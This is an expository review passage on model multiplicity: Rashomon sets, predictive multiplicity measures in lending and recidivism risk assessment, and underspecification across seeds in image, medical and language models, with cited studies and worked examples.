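
For neural networks, researchers can neither list the Rashomon set nor describe its shape. Apicella and colleagues therefore study an "empirical Rashomon set", which contains only the near-best networks that their training runs reached. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) mentions two alternatives to repeated training: deliberately changing a trained network's weights, or switching off random units when it makes predictions. Switching off units takes much less computation than retraining, but all the resulting networks are variations on one original.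 *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) also describes methods that search a Rashomon set for a model with a particular property, such as less discrimination. For networks, these searches can prove that such a model exists but not that none does.

Even for simple models, ordinary fitting may find only part of the Rashomon set. *CASHomon Sets* (2026), which extends Rashomon sets across several model classes and their settings, gives an example from a regression on 30 cases. Linear models fitted with many combinations of ridge and lasso penalties covered only part of the set.

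### The dispute over Occam

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin argues that a large Rashomon effect and a conflict between accuracy and simplicity generally do not occur together. If the outcomes are noisy and simple models approximate complex ones well, some of the many good models will be simple. Rudin thinks Breiman missed this because the only models he considered simple were linear models and CART trees. Breiman gave trees a B for prediction after testing only the trees that CART found.

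This criticism of Breiman is logically correct. Suppose the outcome is positive when exactly one of two independent, evenly split inputs is "yes". Splitting on either input alone does not reduce impurity, so CART may choose an irrelevant variable first. A tree with four endpoints is perfectly accurate, and a program that considers whole trees will find it. But the essay does not compare the error rates of CART and optimized trees, so it does not show how much of the forest's advantage better trees would remove.

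The FICO credit data support Rudin more directly. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, an optimized tree with seven endpoints was about 72% accurate. Boosted trees and an additive model with 11 variables both reached 72.3%, and a support vector machine with curved boundaries reached 72.7%. The two-layer additive model, which people can also interpret, was the most accurate. The accuracies varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the ranking is unreliable, but there is no sign that complexity helped. The data came from a competition whose organizers had thought that no interpretable model would be accurate.

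Rudin had a similar experience predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could understand the regression, and their comments helped Rudin's team correct the data and refine the question.

Hoadley had observed much the same with credit scorecards. Breiman dismissed the method used by Hoadley's company as an exception, but Rudin calls it the norm for noisy data. Most of the evidence for this comes from papers that Rudin co-wrote, and Hoadley's company sold interpretable scorecards, so neither is a disinterested source. On some of the 38 data sets from 2019, the algorithms also performed very differently.

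Rudin exempts problems with little noise, such as recognizing objects in images and processing language, where large neural networks perform far better. A picture of a chair always has the same correct label, so a more complex model can keep improving until it makes almost no mistakes. Breiman's results fit this division fairly well. His forest was far more accurate than a single tree at recognizing letters, but only slightly more accurate on the noisy diabetes data. The forest was also clearly more accurate on the glass data, which fits the division less well, though an optimized tree might have narrowed that gap.

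Breiman was therefore wrong to treat the conflict between accuracy and simplicity as general, but noise does not always remove it. In the example with ten yes-or-no inputs, the outcomes are noisy and vast numbers of trees are equally accurate, yet every simple tree is much less accurate. Credit records and medical tables may rarely show this pattern, because people chose columns such as age and missed payments because each is informative on its own.

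Predicting a patient's survival from an X-ray is harder to classify. The outcome is noisy, but no single pixel means much, and a short list of questions about pixels is unlikely to approximate a good network. A simple model might still work if a radiologist or another network first turned the image into a few meaningful measurements, although the complexity would then be in that earlier step.

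## Equally accurate models that decide differently about the same person, from 2019

A large Rashomon set may contain a simple model, but it may also contain two equally accurate models that lead to opposite decisions on the same person's loan application. Breiman worried that equally accurate models give different accounts of nature. As lenders, courts and hospitals began to use models for decisions about people, researchers also began to study predictive multiplicity, in which models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same person.

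### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures. Both compare a baseline model, usually the most accurate one, with its competitors. The competitors are the other models in its Rashomon set, those whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by at most ε. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competitor would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that a single competitor would change.

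Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan, and three models have the same error rate.

| Person | What happens | Baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | repays | default | repay | repay |
| Ben | repays | repay | default | repay |
| Chloe | defaults | default | default | repay |
| Dev | repays | repay | repay | repay |
| Eva | defaults | default | default | default |

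Each model is wrong about one of the five people. Model A changes the baseline's predictions for Ana and Ben, and model B changes those for Ana and Chloe. Ambiguity is 60%, because three of the five people get a different prediction from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is 40%, because neither competing model changes more than two of the five predictions.

Ambiguity can reach 100% even when every model is fairly accurate. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 cases and four linear models, each wrong about a different 25 cases. Any two models disagree about 50 cases, and no case gets the same prediction from all four.

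Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the baseline's error rate is R, discrepancy is at most 2R + ε. In the table, this limit is 40%, and the models reach it.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) explain in *Model Multiplicity* why better models may still decide differently about the same person. Models have to converge as they approach the best possible predictor, but most are still far from it. Analysts also often gain accuracy by switching to more flexible models, whose predictions depend more on the particular training data and random choices.

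### Searching for the competitors

Marx and colleagues search for competing linear models with integer programming, which solves problems where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. To compute discrepancy, they give each person a variable that is 1 if the new model agrees with the baseline about that person and 0 if it doesn't. The program finds coefficients that make the sum of these variables as small as possible while keeping the error rate within the tolerance. It divides the possibilities into branches and discards any branch that cannot contain a better solution than the best found so far. The program gives an exact answer if it finishes, and upper and lower limits on the answer if it runs out of time.

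To measure ambiguity, the program takes each person in turn and finds the most accurate linear model that reverses the baseline's prediction for that person. If this model's error rate is within the tolerance, the person counts as ambiguous.

Marx and colleagues applied both searches to eight data sets on rearrest or failure to appear in court, each covering between 5,380 and 114,522 people. The best linear models misclassified 31% to 38% of the training cases. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On ProPublica's COMPAS data about rearrest, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%, well below the limit of 66%. When the models predicted rearrest for a violent crime, predictions were ambiguous for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians.

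A less thorough search can miss most of this disagreement. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties to the data on rearrest, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. The variety of the models seems to matter more than their number. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that small sets of models could closely approximate the ambiguity of about two million trees listed by TreeFARMS if the analyst varied both the training data and the models' settings.

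### Conflicting risk scores

Many models report a probability, and a bank or a doctor then applies a cutoff. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, show that two models' probabilities can conflict even when their yes-or-no predictions agree. In a simulation with 400 cases, they compared two linear classifiers with almost the same loss, 0.41 and 0.42. Their yes-or-no predictions were the same, but one model estimated one person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A lender who refuses anyone with a risk above 20% would accept this person using the first model and refuse them using the second.

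Watson-Daniels and colleagues define a person's viable prediction range as the span from the lowest to the highest risk that any competing model gives that person. To estimate it for someone with a baseline risk of 9.3%, they refit the model while requiring that person's risk to be at least 10%, then at least 20%, and so on. A value is viable if the refitted model's loss is still within the tolerance. For logistic regression, they can solve each of these problems exactly without integer programming. Ambiguity is the share of people whose risk changes by at least a chosen amount under at least one competing model, and discrepancy is the largest share whose risk changes by that much under a single competing model.

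The table shows the results for a tolerance of 1% and changes of at least 20 percentage points.

| Prediction | Ambiguity (%) | Discrepancy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3 | 3.6 |
| Apnea | 95.8 | 1.2 |
| Rearrest (COMPAS data) | 51.4 | 5.4 |

For apnea, almost every patient's predicted risk could change by 20 points, but no single competing model would change it that much for more than 1.2% of patients. It would take at least 80 competing models to affect them all. A hospital that replaced its model with any one of them would hardly notice a difference, but a patient who searched for a more favorable model would almost always find one.

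Ambiguity was high for people whose baseline risk was near 50%, and low for people whose records had many duplicates in the data. In simulations, it was also higher for a minority group whose features followed a different pattern from the majority's. This may help explain the results for rearrest, where ambiguity was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for Caucasians and 39% for African Americans. But for violent crime, Marx and colleagues found more ambiguity for African Americans than for Caucasians, so which group has the most ambiguous predictions depends on the outcome and on how one defines a conflict.

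### How often typical models disagree

A person counts as ambiguous even if only one competitor in a million would change the prediction. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead measure how often two models from the same training process agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", this self-consistency is

1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)).

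Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. Cooper and colleagues fitted 100 logistic regressions to random subsamples of the COMPAS data. All 100 predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they were evenly divided about another. When they trained 101 random forests on resampled data, self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the people, which means that at least 19 forests disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, it was close to 0.5, so the prediction was close to a coin toss.

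*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, by Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo, found much less disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Their data covered 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 variables for each, and showed who went back to prison for a new crime within five years. They trained models on earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019, of which 29% ended in a return to prison.

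Singh and Castillo considered scoring systems with whole-number points, in which progress in prison could never raise a person's score. They ran an integer program from ten random seeds to find accurate systems with small differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The search produced 78 models with quite different point values. Two models drawn at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people.

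Similar accuracy does not guarantee this much agreement. According to a formula that Singh and Castillo derive, if 78 models were each wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes were spread as evenly as possible across people, two of them would agree only about 57% of the time. The Catalan models mostly made the same mistakes and disagreed about people close to the cutoff. Singh and Castillo think the extra requirements on the models may have contributed to the agreement. Unlike Marx and colleagues, however, they did not look for a model that would reverse a particular person's prediction. Such a search might find conflicts for some of the people about whom all 78 models agreed.

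### Language models and human reviewers

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, applied ambiguity to language models. They kept the model fixed and varied the prompt in ways that should not matter, such as the order of the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. They tested 16 models on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. A model's accuracy typically varied by less than half a percentage point between prompts, but many models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, but their ambiguities were about 60% and 31%. These are small, older models, and people usually ask open questions, so the rates may be quite different for current systems in ordinary use.

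Conflicting scores do not always lead to conflicting decisions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this at a selective US university with 19,545 applications from the 2021–2022 admissions cycle. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different historical data and, for each application, showed admissions officers the score from one model chosen at random. The two models gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to more than 70% of applicants. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher of their two scores, even when the models disagreed a lot.

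This is good evidence that human reviewers can keep arbitrary differences between models from affecting decisions. However, the university used the score only as a rough guide, with no cutoffs, and the officers also read essays and recommendations. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a lender automatically refuses everyone below a certain score. It also suggests that the scores had little influence on who got in, although they may still have helped officers decide which applications to read first.

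### Freedom to choose and the missing reason

Black, Raghavan and Barocas see predictive multiplicity as both an opportunity and a problem. It is an opportunity because equally accurate models can treat demographic groups differently, so a developer may be able to choose a less discriminatory one without losing accuracy. They cite work by Rodolfa and colleagues that did this in criminal justice, housing and education.

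This matters in US discrimination law, where a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. Black and colleagues cite a 2011 commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to argue that a lender takes a legal risk by using one model when an equally accurate one would have a less unequal effect. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes a duty to search for such models in housing, employment and credit. This would be a substantial change for companies that now stop at the first sufficiently accurate model.

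How much a search can narrow the gaps in error rates between groups depends on the data. In Catalonia, it found models whose error rates differed by no more than about five percentage points between groups on the 2019 releases. But the scoring systems that Singh and Castillo had fitted without trying to narrow the gaps already had average gaps of only 2.5 points in false positives and 5.9 points in false negatives, so there was little room for improvement. A developer who compares hundreds of models on the same test set may also pick one that looks fair there partly by chance.

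When equally accurate models disagree about a person, accuracy no longer explains why that person got a particular decision. If Ana asks why the lender refused her, it can say that the baseline model predicted a default, but it cannot say that it chose that model over model A because the baseline is more accurate. Black, Raghavan and Barocas call this a loss of justifiability.

Legal scholars disagree about whether Ana has a complaint. Pauline Kim argues that nobody is entitled to have a decision maker use one model instead of another that is equally accurate. This supports choosing the less discriminatory model, because the applicants it rejects lose nothing they were entitled to. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrariness is a problem only when many decision makers use the same algorithm, so that one bad prediction shuts a person out everywhere. If every lender used a different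 model, Ana could apply to another lender.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas reply that US credit laws seem designed to prevent careless decisions whether or not the consumer has alternatives. They cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points across the three main credit bureaus. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale regard such differences as evidence of arbitrary assessment, but the differences also give a consumer with one bad score a better chance elsewhere.

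Both sides have a point, but for people in different situations. A variety of models helps Ana if she can easily apply to another lender, but it doesn't help a defendant, who has only one judge and cannot ask for a second risk score.

Reducing unfairness between groups can also make individual decisions more arbitrary. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites work by Long and colleagues showing that group fairness requirements increased disagreement between models about individuals. A developer therefore can't assume that a less discriminatory model will make it easier to give Ana a reason for its decision.

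### Averaging, abstaining and choosing at random

Black, Raghavan and Barocas recommend that developers first write down what they require of a model besides accuracy, and why. A lender might require similar error rates across groups and use only recent banking records. These requirements give applicants part of an answer, but they rarely narrow the choice to one model. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues chose among the competing models by how equal their accuracy was for African Americans and others, and still found 102 models within 1% of the best on this second criterion. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof by Paes and colleagues that some multiplicity is unavoidable with finite data.

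The remaining models can be combined by taking a majority vote of their predictions, as in bagging. In the table of five people, the majority is right about everyone, because each model is wrong about a different person. A vote also makes decisions more consistent. If 55% of possible models would reject an applicant, a single model picked at random has a 55% chance of rejecting them, and a majority vote of 101 models picked at random has about an 84% chance. Black, Raghavan and Barocas consider voting suitable for governments, which have a special duty to be consistent.

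The main objection is that the vote makes a narrow majority look like a clear answer, even though the applicant's case is just as uncertain as before. A vote of many models is also harder to explain than one scoring system, and if all lenders used the same vote, an applicant it rejected could not borrow from any of them.

Another response is to abstain when the models disagree and pass the case to a person. Cooper and colleagues extend bagging to withhold a prediction when self-consistency is too low. They report that this improves accuracy on the remaining cases, as expected if the withheld cases are the hardest. But abstaining may leave a large share of cases undecided. If a court abstained whenever any competing model disagreed, the share of abstentions would equal the ambiguity, which was 44% in the COMPAS data. The people deciding these cases may also be no more consistent than the models.

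Black, Raghavan and Barocas distinguish deliberately choosing a model at random from making an arbitrary choice without knowing it. A developer can pick one model at random and use it for everyone, or pick a new one for each case. Black and her colleagues suggest the first for private lenders and employers, because different companies would then use different models, and the second for minor, repeated decisions such as which advertisement to show.

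A lottery can also reduce unfairness between groups. Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, describe two classifiers that are each 80% accurate but disagree on 29% of cases. The first gives one group a false-positive rate 32 points higher than the other group's, and the second gives it a rate 25 points lower. Randomly using the first classifier in 44% of cases and the second in the rest would equalize the expected rates and keep accuracy at 80%. A standard method for equalizing false-positive rates reduced accuracy to 68% in this example. The lottery affects only people on whom the classifiers disagree, and it gives many of them some chance of a favorable decision. But two people with identical records can get different decisions, and Singh and Castillo note that those affected often dislike random choice.

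Marx and colleagues mention a simpler option of giving people with conflicting predictions the favorable one. Singh and Castillo tested this by assigning each prisoner the lowest of their scores from the 78 models, following the legal principle that doubt should benefit the accused. The table shows the results for the 2019 releases. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: correct predictions among those who returned to prison, and correct predictions among those who did not.

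| | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as currently used | 71.5 | 55.3 | 5.2 | 84.3 |
| One scoring system (average of ten) | 64.6 | 70.0 | 43.0 | 17.0 |
| Lowest score of the 78 models | 71.2 | 70.6 | 27.8 | 31.1 |

Using the lowest score gave a higher balanced accuracy than voting or random choice. Its overall accuracy was 71.2%, barely above the 71% achieved by predicting that nobody would return to prison. Compared with a single scoring system, it produced far fewer false alarms but missed almost twice the share of reoffenders. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs unnecessary detention against new crimes.

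The policy is also harder to apply when places are limited. A court can give every doubtful defendant the benefit of the doubt, but an employer with ten jobs cannot hire everyone that some accurate model would favor. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, studied this kind of problem in health care and found that having many good models helped less than people had hoped. One of their explanations is that all the equally good models can rate the same qualified people as risky, so neither a vote nor a lottery among the models would help those people.

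## Underspecification in deep learning, from 2020

Equally accurate models can give the same applicant different decisions, and they can also react differently when conditions change, for instance when a hospital buys a new camera. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied such differences in large neural networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same network several times, usually changing only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the starting weights. Networks with almost the same error on held-out data differed in how well they recognized pixelated pictures, or in how strongly they associated certain jobs with men or women.

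### Why a model fails in new conditions

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that have about the same held-out error but behave differently on other kinds of data. If held-out error is the only check, arbitrary choices determine which of these models the user gets.

A model can also fail because the wrong feature helps it predict the labels in its training data. In one set of skin photographs, the lesions that doctors had judged to be cancerous often had surgical ink around them. The ink helps to predict cancer in these photographs, so a network that ignores it will have a higher held-out error. But the ink will be missing if the network is used before a doctor has examined the patient. Any network that fits these photographs well should have this defect, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. With underspecification,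 a model that would cope with the new conditions is just as accurate on held-out data as one that would not, and retraining may produce either. It should therefore be possible to require a model that copes without losing held-out accuracy, whereas preventing a network from using the ink would lower that accuracy.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Suppose each infected person infects β others per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. With S susceptible and I infected people in a population of N, the number of infected people changes at the rate

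dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D.

Early in the epidemic, S/N is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts determine only this difference. All three pairs of values in the table give a rate of 0.3, at which infections double about every 2.3 days.

| β | D (days) | β − 1/D | βD | Share of the population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.9% |
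| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 40% |

Infections peak when new cases equal recoveries, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). If almost everyone was susceptible at the start, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these same equations, so the model class contained the true model. They fitted β and D by gradient descent, which improves a first guess in small steps, and the forecast depended on the first guess for D. Counting the early cases more carefully would hardly help to identify the right values. That requires either data from after enough people have been infected to slow the spread, or other evidence. For example, if doctors find that patients stay infectious for five days, D is 5 and β must be 0.5. Epidemiologists use such evidence, including data on how often people meet.

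Neural networks often have more adjustable weights than training cases, so many combinations of weights can fit the data perfectly. The 2020 paper analyzes a network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights stays random and training adjusts only the second. For very large networks and data sets, two networks with different random draws of the first set have the same held-out error. Yet for either network, a small shift of the inputs can roughly triple its error while hardly affecting the other's. The shift must be designed to harm that particular network, so the result doesn't show that ordinary changes have such effects.

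### Fifty networks and a pixelated picture

To look for ordinary effects, the researchers used stress tests, which measure behavior that held-out error does not. A stress test may score a model separately for each group of people, use data from a new source, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. The researchers first checked that the retrained networks had nearly equal held-out error, then measured how much the stress-test results varied across them.

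They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, by training them further on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

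| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. But pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, far more than the differences between seeds, so underspecification explains only a small part of the drop. The researchers think their method understates the problem, because they mostly changed only the seed and not other arbitrary choices, such as the learning rate.

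Models with similar accuracy also gave many conflicting answers. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. Part of this gap comes from the kinds of object in ObjectNet, since the copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of those objects.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly predicted which copies would do well on the corrupted ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) offers a likely reason. Jordan trained an image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and split the test pictures in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other, so their advantage on the first half came almost entirely from which pictures happened to be in it.

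Jordan also found that the networks' errors on different pictures were nearly independent. If a share εᵢ of the runs misclassifies picture i, and there are n pictures, independence implies that the variance of test accuracy is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For the longest training runs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the actual figure was 0.149. If the ResNet-50 copies' scores on ordinary pictures also differed only by chance, those scores could not have predicted anything else. The weak correlation would then be unsurprising, and the wide spread of scores on corrupted pictures would be more informative. Jordan found real differences between runs when the test data came from a different source than the training data, which supports the 2020 study.

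### Genes, medical images and hospital records

Underspecification also occurs in simple linear models, such as genetic risk scores, which are weighted sums of a person's genetic variants. Many variants are so highly correlated that analysts group them into clusters and keep only one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank study to build 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants. The scores had similar errors for other British participants, but their errors varied much more for "non-British" participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. Among British participants, a popular program's standard choice of variants did slightly better than random choices, but among "non-British" participants it did no better.

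As with the lift and the balcony, the choice between two correlated variants can start to matter in a population where the variants occur together less often.

The evidence from medical images is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The new camera supplied only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the ordinary set, but by a test that allowed for this, chance alone would produce such a difference only 0.7% of the time. Two of the copies also differed in how reliable their probabilities were on the new camera, though they were similar on the four familiar ones.

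Ten copies of a network for diagnosing skin conditions seemed to vary more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For three of the four skin types tested, chance could easily explain the variation, with probabilities between 29% and 54%. For the fourth, type IV, the probability was 3%. In four independent tests, at least one result this low would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory.

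They found a clearer effect in a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospitals do most routine blood tests in the morning, but patients who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other times. The timing of a test can therefore reveal that a doctor is worried, but this clue may not work in a hospital with different routines. The researchers trained 15 networks, with five seeds for each of three designs. When they shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, accuracy fell and the networks' scores varied more. The changes reversed many decisions in two networks that differed only in their seed, mostly at different points in the patients' records for each network.

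### Gender and jobs in BERT

BERT is a language model that learns first from a large amount of ordinary text (pretraining) and then from labeled examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task.

One task was to score how similar two sentences are. The models' scores correlated with human judgments at 0.87 to 0.90. To measure gender associations, the researchers had each model score the similarity of "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and took the difference. They repeated this for other jobs and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each job in the United States. This correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

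In another task, where the models had to decide whom a pronoun referred to, their accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across quite different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. On both tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to the gender correlation, so a model could be accurate without a strong correlation.

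Models with the same pretraining tended to have similar gender correlations, especially in the pronoun task. A developer who downloads a pretrained model may inherit correlations that fine-tuning does not remove. The five pretrained versions also differed by 3.35 points on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, more than the gap between the top six models on its public leaderboard.

The researchers found the same pattern in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models were between 83.4% and 84.4% accurate on one standard test set. Their results varied more on most of the stress tests, such as those using sentences with spelling errors or pairs of sentences that share many words although neither follows from the other.

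### Repeated runs of newer language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs of language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The random seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the training text. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss rose suddenly.

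Even so, models of the same size often chose different answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If models choose each of four answers equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two models agree on five of every eight questions.

Gender bias scores varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the cause is small or badly written tests, not real differences in bias. This objection may also apply to the BERT results. Models with the same pretraining gave similar results, so the differences were not just noise from fine-tuning, but a larger and more varied set of sentences might have produced smaller differences.

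In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared these models' next-word probabilities across five of the ten seeds. Early in training the models become more alike, because they mostly learn how common each word is. They then move apart as they start to use the context, even though they are all getting better at prediction. The larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest end up about as different from one another as they were at the start. Predictions also differ more for rare words than for common ones, and more for nouns and verbs than for words such as "the".

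This suggests that scale narrows the spread, but only up to 410 million weights. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that increasing size sometimes widened the spread before narrowing it. The researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Every run failed at the smallest sizes. At intermediate sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, and at larger sizes most runs succeeded. Someone who trained only one network at each size could easily mistake a lucky seed for a sudden effect of scale.

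Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights and retrained the model with 80 different seeds. Ten percent of the training data came from a multiple-choice exam. Among the models with 0.5 billion weights, one group scored near zero on the exam because they did not answer in the required format, and another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion weights all scored in roughly the same range as the second group. This is weaker evidence of underspecification than the addition experiment, because the failed models had not learned a format that was in their training data, and an ordinary test could have detected the failure.

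The differences between seeds reported in 2026 vary with the measure. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion weights averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on standard tests, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. The extra training stage it studied seemed to change the grammar score by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, depending on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of cases it was at least 0.16. By contrast, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports unexpectedly large differences between three identical runs, in its larger models as well as its smallest.

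Seeds can also matter when developers fine-tune a language model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers changed only the seed and measured the effect on a test of 1,000 questions. The variation between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 percentage points of uncertainty from the choice of questions. They concluded that they had been reporting differences between methods too small for their measurements to detect. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a standard deviation of more than four percentage points (a variance of 18.2) across five seeds on one language task. Differences in ordinary accuracy are a milder problem than underspecification, since a developer can see them and keep the better model.

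Few researchers pretrain a large model more than once, because it costs too much. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), even comparisons of training methods on models with 1 to 8 billion weights often use a single run per method. The most capable models are much larger, so it is unclear how much their behavior depends on the random seed.

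### When held-out accuracy predicts transfer

Held-out accuracy is often a good guide to accuracy elsewhere. In 2021 Miller and colleagues compared many models on familiar and new data and found that models with higher accuracy on one usually had higher accuracy on the other, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". This is compatible with underspecification. In the 2020 study, BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures, and it was 12 to 42 percentage points more accurate on every stress test in the table. Held-out accuracy was a good reason to prefer BiT to ResNet-50, but it didn't help in choosing among the 50 copies of ResNet-50.

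Teney, Lin and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern in several real data sets, where models with higher held-out accuracy did worse on new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained thousands of models and searched the new data for groups of cases where the relationship between the two accuracies is reversed. They found that such groups can be large even when the overall correlation is strong and positive.

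Among models that recognize animals in wildlife camera pictures, accuracy at familiar locations had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy at a new location. On a subset of 1,000 of the new pictures, about 16% of the total, the correlation was −0.77. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. The overall correlation can be positive even when it is negative on most of the images, if accuracy on the rest changes much more. For example, a model that is 2 points less accurate than another on 77% of the images and 20 points more accurate on the rest is about 3 points more accurate overall.

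A program that searches for a negative correlation may find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked the groups it found on models not used in the search. Randomly chosen groups kept the positive correlation, and groups of the most often misclassified cases had almost no correlation. The groups with a negative correlation probably reflect structural failures more than underspecification, because the features that raised accuracy on the familiar data seem to have lowered it on these groups.

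### D'Amour's reply to Breiman and the proposed remedies

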